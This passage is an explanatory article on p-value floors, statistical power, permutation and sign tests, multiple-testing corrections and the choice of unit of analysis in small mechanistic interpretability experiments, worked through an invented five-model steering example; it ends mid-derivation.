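# Statistical power and the smallest attainable p-values in small interpretability experiments

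## What does a statistical test add to an interpretability experiment?

Interpretability researchers study how neural networks arrive at their outputs by examining, and often altering, the computation inside them. Their experiments often compare only a handful of separately trained networks, because each additional network requires its own training run, even if each one yields thousands of measurements. With only five networks, for example, some tests cannot reach the usual threshold for significance whatever the data, and those that can tend to detect only large effects.

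### What interpretability researchers measure

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach another practical goal, such as controlling it. Some researchers take the network apart and try to work out what each part does. Others start from a human concept, such as grammatical gender, and look for the parts that correspond to it. Both groups work mainly with *activations*, the numbers each layer computes as the network processes a text. The activations at one layer and one position in the text form a vector, and a *direction* is a vector in the same space.

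*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys interpretability methods. In *probing*, a researcher trains a simple classifier to predict a property of the text, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations alone. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, though the network may never use it.

*Activation patching* tests whether a network uses a particular component. The researcher runs the network on one prompt, replaces the component's activations with those recorded on another prompt, and measures how much the output changes. *Ablation* removes the component's contribution, for example by setting its activations to zero or to their average. If the behaviour deteriorates, the network needed the component for that behaviour.

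*Steering* means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the network runs and recording how its behaviour changes. Researchers often compute the direction by subtracting the average activation on examples without the behaviour from the average on examples with it.

A *sparse autoencoder* is an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Researchers call the entries *features* and label each one by reading the texts on which it is most active.

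Patching and ablation experiments usually end in a single number, such as an average change in the output. Asiaee (2026) argues in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that it is hard to tell from this number alone whether the researcher has found a stable causal effect or an accident of which cases were sampled. A statistical test addresses that doubt, as the following invented experiment shows.

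A team trains five models independently and builds a steering direction, direction A, by the same procedure in each. It has to rebuild the direction for each model because separately trained networks do not share a coordinate system. The team adds the direction to the activations and records a behaviour score, such as a rating of how flattering the model's answers are. It then repeats the measurement with a random direction and takes the difference between the two scores. Barez and colleagues recommend random directions as one of several baselines, because a network may behave oddly when anything disturbs its activations. The team does the same for another direction, B.

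| Invented data | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction A | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.96 | 0.24 |
| Direction B | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The standard deviation describes how widely the five values scatter around their mean.

### Claims that need a test and claims that do not

A team can check directly whether adding direction A to model 1 raises the score on one particular prompt. A network with fixed weights computes the same thing each time it processes the same text, so the team can run it with and without the direction and compare the scores. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) makes this point about patching, where a researcher can calculate a component's effect exactly for one input and one replacement. The calculation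 involves no sampling, so there is no chance variation for a p-value to measure.

The claim that something happens in this network is an *existence claim*. It can be false because of a programming error or because any disturbance would have had the same effect, but a good control guards against these errors better than a larger sample does. If the model draws its answers at random, its score will fluctuate, so the team should test over repeated answers, though the conclusion still applies only to that model. Neuroscientists who record from two or three monkeys face the same situation. In *What to do if N is two?*, Fries and Maris (2021) defend single-animal studies with the example of a talking dog, since an editor who received a credible report of one would probably not ask for a larger sample.

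A *general claim* extends beyond the cases the team observed. For example, the team might claim that direction A would also raise the score on other prompts or in a sixth model. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, calls research *idiographic* if it describes an individual case and *nomothetic* if it seeks what holds across cases. The paper argues that interpretability research mostly has nomothetic aims but works on particular models.

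How much a finding varies beyond the observed cases has to be measured, and the evidence so far gives little reason to assume that it stays the same. Méloux and colleagues measured the effects of connections inside GPT-2 small, an early language model, and found that a typical connection's effect had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. They also searched for *circuits*, the subnetworks responsible for a behaviour, in three small models on three tasks, repeating the search on 100 randomly redrawn sets of prompts. On average, only 56% of the connections that appeared in either of two such circuits appeared in both. Part of this instability comes from the approximate scoring methods that make the search computationally feasible, and better methods might reduce it. But a circuit found on one set of prompts is still weak evidence about the circuit that another set would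 produce.

Training runs also vary, more in some properties than in others. Trott examined Pythia models of four sizes, with nine *seeds* (random starting values of a training run) at each size, and looked for attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token (a word or piece of a word). These heads emerged at a similar point in all four sizes, after about a thousand training steps, but their location in the network differed much more between seeds and between sizes. Someone who had studied just one of these models could have generalised correctly about the timing and wrongly about the location, and could not have learned from that model alone that the two differed in this way. Barez and colleagues likewise report good evidence across the field that independently trained models arrive at similar algorithms, but weaker evidence that they represent information in the same way.

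A general claim also has to specify the population it covers. If the five invented models differ only in their seed, that population is all the models that the same training recipe could produce. "Language models" is a much vaguer population, and Trott doubts that anyone can yet say what a representative sample of it would be. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review by statisticians, likewise reports no consensus on how to judge whether an interpretation generalises. Asiaee proposes that researchers write down the quantity they are estimating as an average over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. Readers would then know what the sample is supposed to represent, though the sample would be no larger.

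Repeating an experiment once or twice helps less than people might expect. Fries and Maris cite a saying from monkey research that "One monkey is an anecdote, two monkeys are perpetual truth," and then calculate how much a second monkey adds. Suppose each animal is tested separately, with a test that gives a false positive in 5% of animals without the effect and never misses a real one. If only 18% of all monkeys had the effect, two animals out of two would still test positive one time in twenty. Two successes out of two therefore support the conclusion that at least 18% of monkeys have the effect, and three out of three raise the figure to 34%. Supporting the claim that at least half of monkeys have it takes five out of five.

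### The vocabulary of testing

To test a general claim, a researcher assumes that there is no effect (the *null hypothesis*) and calculates how unusual the data would be if that were true. In the invented experiment, the null hypothesis would be that direction A changes the score no more than a random direction does, averaged over all the models the recipe could produce.

The familiar t-test condenses the data into one number, which Fries and Maris write as

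T = √N × M / s,

where N is the number of models, M the mean difference and s the standard deviation. T grows when the effect is large, when the models agree with one another, and when there are more of them. It comes to 8.9 for direction A and 0.88 for direction B.

The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. The t-test gives p = 0.0009 for direction A and p = 0.43 for direction B. Both values assume that the five models are independent and that the differences follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a p-value depends on all such assumptions at once. A small p-value may mean that the null hypothesis is false, or that the team tried twenty directions and reported the best.

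The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, since the calculation starts by assuming that it is. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found this misinterpretation and related errors widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

The *significance level*, or alpha, is the largest p-value at which the researcher rejects the null hypothesis. By convention it is usually 0.05, and the researcher should fix it before seeing the data. At that level, the t-test rejects the null hypothesis for direction A but not for direction B.

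These p-values are *two-sided*, meaning that both large falls and large rises in the score count as evidence against the null hypothesis. In a *one-sided* test, only changes in a direction the researcher named beforehand count. This halves the t-test's p-value when the data go the predicted way, but the test can't detect an effect in the opposite direction, however large. Choosing the side after looking at the data doubles the rate of false alarms.

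A test can go wrong in two ways. A *false positive* occurs when the team announces an average effect for direction B and there is none. Alpha is the rate of false positives that a valid test allows when the null hypothesis is true. A *false negative* occurs when direction B does have an effect but the test fails to reject the null hypothesis. The *power* of a test is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when the effect has some stated size.

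The *sign test* makes power easy to calculate. It counts how many differences are positive and ignores their size, and its null hypothesis is that a rise and a fall are equally likely. Suppose direction A would raise the score in 90% of the models the team might train. With five models, a one-sided sign test reaches p ≤ 0.05 only if the score rises in all five. The probability of that is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so the team would fail to detect the effect in about four experiments out of ten.

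An *effect size* measures how big the effect is, which the test does not. The simplest effect size is the mean difference, 0.96 points for direction A and 0.10 for direction B. Cohen's d divides that mean by the standard deviation, so it does not depend on the scale of the score. It is about 4 for direction A, which is enormous by the standards of most sciences, and about 0.4 for direction B.

A *confidence interval* adds a measure of the uncertainty in the estimated effect. Greenland and colleagues describe the 95% interval as the range of effect sizes that would not be rejected if each were tested at the 0.05 level. Over many valid experiments, 95% of intervals built this way contain the true effect. The t-test gives an interval from 0.66 to 1.26 for direction A and from −0.22 to 0.42 for direction B.

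### Two puzzles

Direction A raised the score in all five models, and the t-test gave a p-value far below 0.05. On the same data, the two-sided sign test gives p = 0.0625, which is not significant. This is the smallest p-value the test can give with five models, because five differences will all have the same sign by chance 6.25% of the time. Fries and Maris put the minimum for a significant sign test at six animals if it is two-sided and five if it is one-sided. The t-test gives a much smaller p-value because it also uses the sizes of the differences and assumes they are normally distributed, which five numbers are too few to check. The sign test may be discarding good evidence, or the t-test's result may depend too heavily on its assumption.

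The result for direction B, p = 0.43 with a mean close to zero, does not show that the direction has no effect. Greenland and colleagues list that conclusion among the standard misreadings, because a p-value above 0.05 leaves "no effect" as only one of many hypotheses that fit the data, and in a small study noise can hide even a large effect. The interval for direction B includes zero, but it also includes 0.4, which is more than 40% of the mean effect of direction A. The experiment is therefore inconclusive if a change of 0.4 points would matter to the team, but if only a change of a full point would matter, the five values are evidence against an effect that large.

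## How small can the p-value of a small experiment get?

The two-sided sign test gave a p-value of 0.0625 for direction A. This is the test's *p-value floor*, the smallest p-value it can return at that sample size. Any test that computes its p-value by counting equally likely arrangements of the data has a floor, and a team can calculate it before training any models.

### Counting sign patterns

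Suppose an experiment yields n paired differences, one from each model, and none is exactly zero. Each difference is positive or negative, so there are 2ⁿ possible patterns of signs. Under the null hypothesis, each model is equally likely to show a rise or a fall, so if the models are independent, every pattern has probability 1/2ⁿ. The strongest evidence for a rise is the one pattern in which all n differences are positive, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/2ⁿ. A two-sided test treats n falls as equally extreme, which doubles the smallest possible p-value to 2/2ⁿ, or 2¹⁻ⁿ.

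If one model's difference is negative and the rest are positive, the p-value is n + 1 times the smallest attainable value, because the n patterns with exactly one negative difference count towards it along with the all-positive pattern. With eight models, the p-value is 0.0078 if all the differences are positive but 0.070 if only seven are. With nine models, eight positive differences give 0.039, which is still below 0.05.

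| Pairs (n) | Sign patterns | One-sided floor | Two-sided floor | Two-sided p with one dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.063 | 0.125 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.031 | 0.063 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.016 | 0.031 | 0.22 |
| 7 | 128 | 0.0078 | 0.016 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.0039 | 0.0078 | 0.070 |
| 9 | 512 | 0.0020 | 0.0039 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.00098 | 0.0020 | 0.021 |
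| 11 | 2,048 | 0.00049 | 0.00098 | 0.012 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 0.00024 | 0.00049 | 0.0063 |

A two-sided sign test therefore needs at least 6 pairs to reach the 0.05 level, 8 to reach 0.01 and 11 to reach 0.001. A one-sided test needs one pair fewer in each case. If one pair goes against the rest, the two-sided test needs at least 9, 12 and 15 pairs. These figures are worth checking before setting a threshold. One registered study, discussed in a later section, adopted a rule that no data could have met.

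Pairs with no difference (ties) do not count towards n, so they can quickly shrink a small sample. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) compared AI code-review pipelines on eight files with planted defects. It is an evaluation study, not an interpretability study, but the arithmetic is the same. In one comparison, a pipeline found the defect more often than its rival in five files, less often in none, and equally often in three. With no ties, the p-value could have been as low as 0.0078, but the three ties reduced n to five, and the p-value was 0.0625.

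In the invented experiment, a sixth model would settle the question for direction A, since another rise in the score would bring the p-value down to 0.031 and a fall would bring it up to 0.22. Direction B raised the score in three models and lowered it in two. This is the most even split possible with five models, so the p-value is 1.

### Why magnitudes do not lower the floor

Two other tests use the sizes of the differences as well as their signs. The *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* ranks the differences from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. The *sign-flip test* uses the sizes themselves and compares the observed mean difference with the mean under every possible assignment of plus and minus signs. Both tests assume that, under the null hypothesis, a difference of −0.8 would have been as likely as one of 0.8. This assumption is stronger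 than the sign test's, because it requires rises and falls to match in size as well as in frequency.

Both tests still compute their p-values from the 2ⁿ sign patterns. For direction A, all five values are positive, so flipping some but not all of the signs brings the mean closer to zero. Only 2 of the 32 patterns give a mean at least as far from zero as the observed 0.96, and both the sign-flip and signed-rank tests give p = 2/32 = 0.0625. For direction B, 16 of the 32 patterns give a mean at least as far from zero as the observed 0.10, so the sign-flip test gives p = 0.50, close to the t-test's 0.43.

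Majhi (2026), in *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations*, states this floor as a formal proposition. The paper studies how image classifiers separate classes, such as cats and dogs, from layer to layer. The activations for each class form a cloud of points, and a topological measure records how much two clouds overlap. To test whether the overlap changes between two layers or two stages of training, Majhi divides the images into F separate groups, or *folds*, and calculates the change on each fold. The p-value is

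p = (number of sign patterns whose mean is at least as far from zero as the observed mean) / 2^F.

A pattern and its exact opposite give means equally far from zero, so at least two patterns always count and p cannot be less than 2/2^F. The test can therefore reject at level alpha only if 2^(F−1) is at least 1/alpha, which for 0.05 means at least six folds. Majhi uses eight folds, so the smallest possible p is 2/256, or about 0.0078.

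Magnitudes help when the differences don't all have the same sign. Suppose seven of eight differences are positive. The sign test gives 0.070 regardless of the size of the negative difference. The signed-rank test gives 0.016 if the negative difference is the smallest in magnitude, 0.039 if it is the third smallest, 0.055 if it is the fourth smallest and 0.20 if it is the largest. If one model has a small negative difference and the rest are positive, the signed-rank test can reach significance with seven models, while the sign test needs nine. With six models, magnitudes make no difference at the 0.05 level, because the signed-rank test's second-smallest possible p-value is already 4/64, or 0.0625.

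A t-test has no minimum p-value because its statistic can take infinitely many values, as *Nonparametric tests* (Krzywinski and Altman, 2014) points out. This relies on the assumption of normality, which a later section evaluates.

### Two separate groups

Some experiments have no natural pairs. A team might train four models on ordinary data and four on filtered data, and ask whether a probe works better in one group than in the other. If the filtering makes no difference, the labels "ordinary" and "filtered" are interchangeable, and every way of dividing the eight models into two groups of four is equally likely. For groups of n₁ and n₂ there are

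C(n₁ + n₂, n₁) = (n₁ + n₂)! / (n₁! × n₂!)

such divisions. The most extreme one puts all the highest scores in one group, so the one-sided floor is one over the number of divisions. The two-sided floor is usually twice that.

| Group sizes | Divisions | One-sided floor | Two-sided floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 6 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 3 and 3 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 3 and 4 | 35 | 0.029 | 0.057 |
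| 4 and 4 | 70 | 0.014 | 0.029 |
| 4 and 6 | 210 | 0.0048 | 0.0095 |
| 5 and 5 | 252 | 0.0040 | 0.0079 |

With three models in each group, the p-value can just reach 0.05, but only if the team predicted the direction of the difference in advance. For a fixed total number of models, equal groups give the smallest possible p-value. With eight models, the minimum in a two-sided test is 0.029 if they are split four and four, and 0.071 if they are split two and six.

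The table applies to the *rank-sum test*, which replaces scores with their ranks, and to permutation tests on the difference in means when the groups are the same size. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, note that swapping two groups of the same size gives the same absolute difference, but that groups of different sizes can't be swapped this way. With three models against four, a permutation test on the absolute difference in means can therefore return 1/35, or 0.029, while the smallest possible p-value from the two-sided rank-sum test is 0.057.

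The smallest p-value that ten measurements can give is 0.0079 if they form two groups of five and 0.0625 if they form five pairs. This is because there are 252 ways to divide ten measurements into two groups of five but only 32 ways to assign signs to five differences. The team in the invented experiment cannot use the two-group test, though, because it measured direction A and the random direction in the same five models, so the two sets of scores are not independent. Pairing also removes the variation between models, which may matter more than the smallest attainable p-value once there are enough pairs for a significant result to be possible.

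### Random relabellings

The number of divisions grows quickly. Two groups of twenty have about 138 billion, so researchers usually examine a random selection of B relabellings and count the number b that give a result at least as extreme as the observed one. The obvious estimate of the p-value is b/B. Phipson and Smyth show that this estimate makes false positives too common, and that the correct formula is

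p = (b + 1) / (B + 1).

Under the null hypothesis, the observed labelling is one more random labelling, so the observed result is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 results from the observed and drawn labellings. It ranks first with probability 1/(B + 1), which is therefore the smallest p-value the data can support. A p-value of zero would mean that the null hypothesis could not have produced the observed result, even though the observed labelling is one of those it allows.

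Omitting the correction raises the false-positive rate, and Phipson and Smyth give a formula for the true rate. With 20 relabellings, a researcher who rejects whenever b/B is at most 0.05 has a true false-positive rate of 2/21, or 9.5%. With 100 relabellings and a threshold of 0.001, the true rate is about 1%, ten times what the researcher intended. The problem is worst when there are many tests. In Phipson and Smyth's genetics example, a team tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 relabellings each. Even if no gene had any effect, about 30 would receive a p-value of exactly zero, and no correction for multiple testing could remove them because zero multiplied by any number is zero. The same would happen to a team that screened 30,000 autoencoder features this way.

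Drawing more relabellings lowers the floor that comes from random drawing, but not the one that comes from the sample. With five pairs whose differences all have the same sign, the observed pattern and its opposite make up 2 of the 32 possible sign patterns, so the full list gives a p-value of 0.0625. Ten thousand random draws will give a value close to that, but a small number of draws can give a lower one by luck. Twenty draws miss both patterns about 27% of the time, and the formula then returns 1/21, or 0.048. The test still has a valid error rate, but whether the result counts as significant depends on the random number generator. With so few patterns, a team can easily enumerate them all.

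When sampling is unavoidable, the corrected formula is valid with any number of draws. According to Phipson and Smyth, the only drawback of using few draws is lower power.

### One result against random controls

Interpretability researchers most often meet the floor in another form. They have one direction, circuit or trained network, and they compare its score with the scores of k random controls. If the real one is no different from the controls under the null hypothesis, each of the k + 1 scores is equally likely to be the highest. This is the two-group calculation with a group of one, and it gives

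p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (k + 1),

with a floor of 1/(k + 1). At least 19 controls are needed for 0.05, 99 for 0.01 and 999 for 0.001. With exactly 19, the real direction has to beat every one of them. With 99 it can lose to four and still reach 0.05, so extra controls make the result less dependent on a single lucky control. If the team would have accepted an unusually low score as well as a high one, the numbers roughly double, and 0.05 requires 39.

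Each additional random direction requires only another run of the same model, so there is no good reason to stop at five. Control networks that need training take more compute. A fine-tuning study in the next section has four runs, so its p-value cannot be lower than 1/5. A large k also does not substitute for testing more models. If a direction in model 1 beats 999 random directions, the p-value of 0.001 applies only to model 1.

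The controls also have to be a fair comparison, which is harder to achieve than having enough of them. In a 2009 neuroscience study, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found regions of its brain that apparently predicted the emotional content. They had tested a great many regions without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that networks with random weights are interpretability's equivalent of the salmon. These networks have learned nothing, yet earlier researchers found plausible explanations in them using saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches.

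The paper's own demonstration uses BERT, an early language model, with random weights. The researchers passed 300 sentences from film reviews through it and trained a simple probe to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The probe did better than guessing. This is easier to explain than the salmon result, because a random network still turns different words into different activations, and a probe can presumably learn which activations go with words like "awful". So the null hypothesis that the probe is guessing is false for both random and trained networks, and testing it with enough sentences will give an arbitrarily small p-value. That p-value is correct, but it does not show that the network learned anything about sentiment.

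Méloux and colleagues propose comparing the trained network with random ones, using the rank formula above. They trained probes for sentiment on every layer of trained BERT and of 20 copies with random weights. Every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but none differed significantly from the random networks. For part-of-speech tags, only the middle layers did. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a single random network that matched the trained one would have made the result non-significant. The sentiment result is therefore weak evidence that training contributed nothing, especially as the trained model's advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers. It does show that the comparison with guessing had greatly exaggerated the finding.

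A random network is also a weak control. The same paper calls the removal of dead-salmon results "a very low bar", since beating a random network shows only that training changed something relevant. Random directions have a similar problem. A steering direction computed from real activations points along directions in which the model's activations vary, whereas a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions mostly does not. A steering direction might therefore beat 19 random ones whichever concept the team had in mind. A stricter control would shuffle the labels of the examples and compute each control direction by the same procedure as the real one.

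Majhi ran a permutation test with shuffled class labels on the raw pixels of handwritten digits, with no network involved, and found significant separation between all 45 pairs of digits. The null hypothesis, that the classes are interchangeable, was false before any training. If Majhi had tested only a trained network, the same 45 significant results could easily have been mistaken for an effect of training. As Majhi observes, distinct classes are almost never interchangeable at any layer, so the informative tests compare one layer or stage of training with another.

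Even a well-chosen comparison can mislead if the score measures something other than what was intended. In an earlier version of that analysis, the overlap score had units of length, so it grew as the activations spread out during training. Of 12,375 sign-flip tests, 5,633 were significant, and every significant change in the first pass through the training data pointed in the wrong direction. After Majhi divided the score by the scale of the activations, 2,707 remained significant and the direction was right. The test was exact both times, but in the earlier version it had correctly detected a change in the size of the activations.

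### A p-value at its floor is not a measure of strength

When p-values of 0.05 and 0.001 are each the smallest their experiments could produce, the difference between them may come entirely from the number of controls, though researchers sometimes read the 0.001 as stronger evidence of a large effect. A direction that narrowly beats 19 random directions gets 0.05, and so does one that beats them by a factor of 100. Both would get 0.001 against 999 random directions if they ranked first again.

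In a third experiment, Méloux and colleagues tested whether the activations of a small Pythia model contain the geographical coordinates of places. They compared its layers with those of 20 versions in which they randomised the weights after the initial word embeddings. In the final layers, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the average of the randomised versions. The rank test cannot give a p-value below 0.048 here, and it would give the same value to a network that barely came first. Majhi's 45 pairs of digits were also all significant, but the remaining overlap, as a share of what shuffled labels would produce, ranged from 5% for the digits 0 and 1 to 61% for 4 and 9.

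When a p-value is at its floor, it therefore helps to report the floor, the number of units or draws it depends on, and the effect size. Readers can then tell whether the evidence or the test's floor limited the p-value.

### When a 5% test makes fewer than 5% errors

Tests that count arrangements can return only certain p-values. With eight pairs, the two-sided sign test can give only 0.0078, 0.070, 0.29, 0.73 or 1, so a researcher who rejects at 0.05 will reject only when all eight differences agree. If the null hypothesis is true, that happens with probability 0.0078, so the false-positive rate is below 1% rather than the nominal 5%. Statisticians call such a test *conservative*. Kwon calculated this for the code-review study and noted that the design could use only about a sixth of its nominal error rate.

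When a test's actual false-positive rate is below the chosen level, the test misses real effects that it could have detected by tolerating more false positives. The size of this gap varies with the sample size, so adding pairs to a sign test can make it less likely to detect an effect. At the 0.05 level, the test's actual false-positive rate is 3.1% with six pairs, 1.6% with seven and 0.8% with eight. It rises to 3.9% with nine, because the result can then be significant even if one pair goes the other way. If a direction again raises the score in 90% of models, the chance of a significant result is 53% with six models, 43% with eight and 77% with nine. Anyone planning to train eight models for a sign test should consider training nine, or stopping at six.

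Tests that use magnitudes have more attainable p-values, so their actual false-positive rates fall less far below 5%. With eight pairs and no coincidences among the sizes, the sign-flip test can return any multiple of 2/256. The largest one below 0.05 is 12/256, so the test's actual false-positive rate is 4.7%, although its smallest attainable p-value is the same as the sign test's. The rank-sum test falls between the sign test and the sign-flip test. Krzywinski and Altman work through groups of six and four, where the two-sided p-values nearest to 0.05 are 0.038 and 0.067, so a test at the 5% level has a false-positive rate of 3.8%. For two groups of five, the actual rate is 3.2%. A later section on remedies covers adjusted versions of the p-value, such as the mid-p-value, which partly close the gap to 5%.

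### Many tests at once

The floor on the p-value matters most when a team runs many tests, because corrections for multiple testing lower the significance threshold but not the floor. If a team ablates each of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small and tests each one at an actual false-positive rate of 5%, about seven heads would appear important even if none were. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests, which keeps the probability of even one false positive at or below 5%. Each head then needs a p-value of at most 0.05/144, or about 0.00035.

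For paired differences, the two-sided floor first drops below 0.00035 at 13 pairs, and all 13 differences must have the same sign to reach it. With 12 pairs, no head could pass, however large its effect. Two separate groups would need at least seven models in one and eight in the other. If the team ranked each head against random controls, it would need 2,879 controls per head.

Krzywinski and Altman give a smaller example, in which six comparisons between groups of six and four are too many because the smallest attainable p-value, 0.0095, is higher than 0.05/6. They calculate that 10 comparisons require groups of about five and six, 100 require seven and eight, and 1,000 require nine and nine. The required sample grows slowly with the number of tests because each additional unit roughly halves the smallest attainable p-value. Kwon made four comparisons, and the smallest p-value was 0.0625.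 The Holm correction, a refinement of Bonferroni that also multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, raised it to 0.25.

Many researchers instead control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the results they declare significant. The usual Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values and compares the i-th smallest with i × 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests. A test can therefore pass more easily when many others also have small p-values. Majhi applied the procedure to families of 45 class pairs. A single pair at the floor of 0.0078 could not pass, because its threshold would be 0.0011, but eight pairs at the floor pass together. A stricter version, valid under any dependence between the tests, rejects nothing unless at least 31 of the 45 pairs are at the floor. Of the 2,707 significant changes, 254 survived this version, all from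 the first step of training. The later changes may still be real, because with eight folds the stricter version could hardly have confirmed changes confined to a few pairs.

A team can sometimes avoid part of the penalty. In 1990 the statistician Tarone observed that a test whose floor is above the corrected threshold cannot produce a false positive, so it doesn't need to be corrected for. *Identifying Higher-order Combinations of Binary Features* (2014) applies the idea to searches over combinations of yes-or-no variables, where a researcher can calculate the floor from a table's row and column totals without looking at the cells that contain the result. The method is legitimate for this reason, since dropping tests after seeing which ones looked unpromising would be cheating.

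*Familywise Error Rate Controlling Procedures for Discrete Data* (Zhu and Guo, 2017) defines the procedure formally. For each k, starting from 1, the researcher counts the tests whose smallest attainable p-value is at or below alpha/k, and stops at the first k where the count is at most k. The threshold is alpha divided by that k.

Suppose a team tests 200 autoencoder features with a two-sided sign test over pairs of prompts, leaving out pairs in which the feature is inactive. Ten features have ten usable pairs each, so their p-values can't go below 0.0020. The other 190 have four or fewer, so theirs can't go below 0.125. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/200, or 0.00025, which no feature can reach. Tarone's procedure gives k = 10 and a threshold of 0.05/10, or 0.005, so any of the ten features can pass if all its pairs differ in the same direction. The procedure helps here because the smallest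 attainable p-value varies between features. If all 200 features had ten usable pairs, none could pass under either method.

Oddly, under Tarone's procedure, a more lenient significance level can make a result lose significance. Suppose a team runs two sign tests. In one, eight of nine differences are positive (p = 0.039). The other has only five pairs, so its p-value cannot be lower than 0.0625. At the 0.05 level, the five-pair test cannot reach significance, so the nine-pair test is judged against the full 0.05 and passes. At the 0.07 level, both tests could reach significance, so the threshold is halved to 0.035 and the nine-pair test fails.

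Later procedures avoid this. Zhu and Guo's procedure uses every p-value a test can return, not just the smallest. To correct an observed p-value, the researcher adds up each test's probability of returning a value at least as small under its null hypothesis. For a feature with ten unanimous pairs in the example above, the ten testable features contribute 0.00195 each and the other 190 contribute nothing, so the corrected p-value is 0.02. A Bonferroni correction would multiply it by 200, giving 0.39. *Optimal exact tests for multiple binary endpoints* (2016) warns that corrections which ignore the gaps between possible p-values often make exact tests even more conservative.

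## What counts as one observation: a token, a prompt, a feature or a trained model?

Every p-value floor depends on n, the number of independent observations, and in an interpretability experiment n can usually be counted in several ways. Suppose the team with five models measures the effect of direction A on 200 prompts in each, which gives 1,000 differences. The sign test's floor is too low to matter if each difference counts as an observation, but it is still 0.0625 if each model counts as one. The team has to choose a *unit of analysis*, the thing it counts as one independent observation, and the right choice depends on the claim it wants to make.

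### The claim decides the unit

A sample supports conclusions about the population it came from. If the team draws 200 prompts at random from a large collection and runs them on model 1, it learns how model 1 would behave on the rest of the collection, but not how a sixth model would behave, because every prompt went through the same network. To learn about other models, the team has to sample models, and it has only five. This is why n is often small in interpretability experiments, even though prompts are easy to get.

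Interpretability measurements are usually nested: tokens belong to responses, responses to prompts, prompts to tasks, and all of them to a particular trained model.

| What the researcher samples | Claim the sample can support |
|---|---|
| Tokens in one response | What the activations are like in this response |
| Responses to one prompt | How this model tends to answer this prompt |
| Prompts from one task | How this model handles prompts of this kind |
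| Tasks | How this model behaves across such tasks |
| Seeds of one training recipe | How models from this recipe behave |
| Recipes or model families | How a wider class of models behaves |

A large sample at one level, such as tokens, does not compensate for a small sample at a higher level, such as models. Ten thousand tokens from 50 responses by one model give a sample size of 50 for a claim about responses and one for a claim about models. Treating repeated measurements of one unit as independent is called *pseudoreplication*.

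A researcher who tests 500 features from one sparse autoencoder can generalise to the other features in that autoencoder, but a second autoencoder may contain different ones. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that autoencoders trained on identical data share only about 30% of their features. It also cites an audit of GPT-2 small in which 146 features passed a threshold corrected for multiple testing. The strongest had a Cohen's d of 2.93, yet it ranked first in only one of five seeded runs. Similarly, a study that examines eight concepts with 500 prompts each has an n of eight if it draws a conclusion about concepts in general.

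The unit also can't be smaller than the thing that receives the treatment. If a team trains four models on filtered data and four on ordinary data, each model receives the treatment as a whole, and all the prompts run through it share the effects of its training, so the comparison has eight observations. If the team instead compares direction A with a random direction inside model 1, every prompt receives both treatments, so prompts can be the units for a claim about model 1.

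### Ten thousand tokens from fifty responses

Neighbouring tokens resemble each other more than researchers might expect. When the small reasoning model R1-Qwen-1.5B answers 50 multiple-choice exam questions, it produces over 10,000 activation vectors at layer 10, one per token. A logistic regression classifier trained on four-fifths of these vectors can identify which of the 50 responses a remaining token came from more than 90% of the time. A random forest does so 65% of the time, and guessing would succeed 2% of the time.

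Treating tokens as independent can inflate a probe's measured accuracy. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on activations to predict, partway through a response, whether the final answer will be wrong. All the tokens in a response share one label. If the researcher splits the tokens at random into training and test sets, almost every test token has close neighbours in the training set with the same label. The probe can then score well by recognising the response and reproducing its label, even if the activations contain no general sign of error. Holding out whole responses prevents this, because the probe is then tested only on responses it did not train on.

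Pooling can also produce an apparent correlation when there is little evidence of one. Suppose a researcher uses two methods to measure how strongly each sentence in a response influences the later ones, and each method produces a table of 10,000 numbers for each of 20 responses. The two tables are positively related in 11 responses and negatively related in nine. Chance could easily have reversed that split, and a sign test on the 20 responses gives p = 0.82. If the researcher pools the points from all the responses, roughly 110,000 count towards a positive relationship and 90,000 towards a negative one. If the points were independent, that split would be about 45 standard deviations from even.

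It is safer to calculate one correlation for each response and test the 20 correlations. Significance is still attainable with this approach. If 18 of the 20 were positive, the sign test would give p = 0.0004.

### What repeated measurements are worth

Reducing each unit to one number may seem to waste the other measurements, but they do make that number more precise. How much they help depends on how strongly they are correlated. Suppose there are n units with m measurements each, every measurement has variance σ², and any two measurements from the same unit have correlation r. The variance of the overall mean is then

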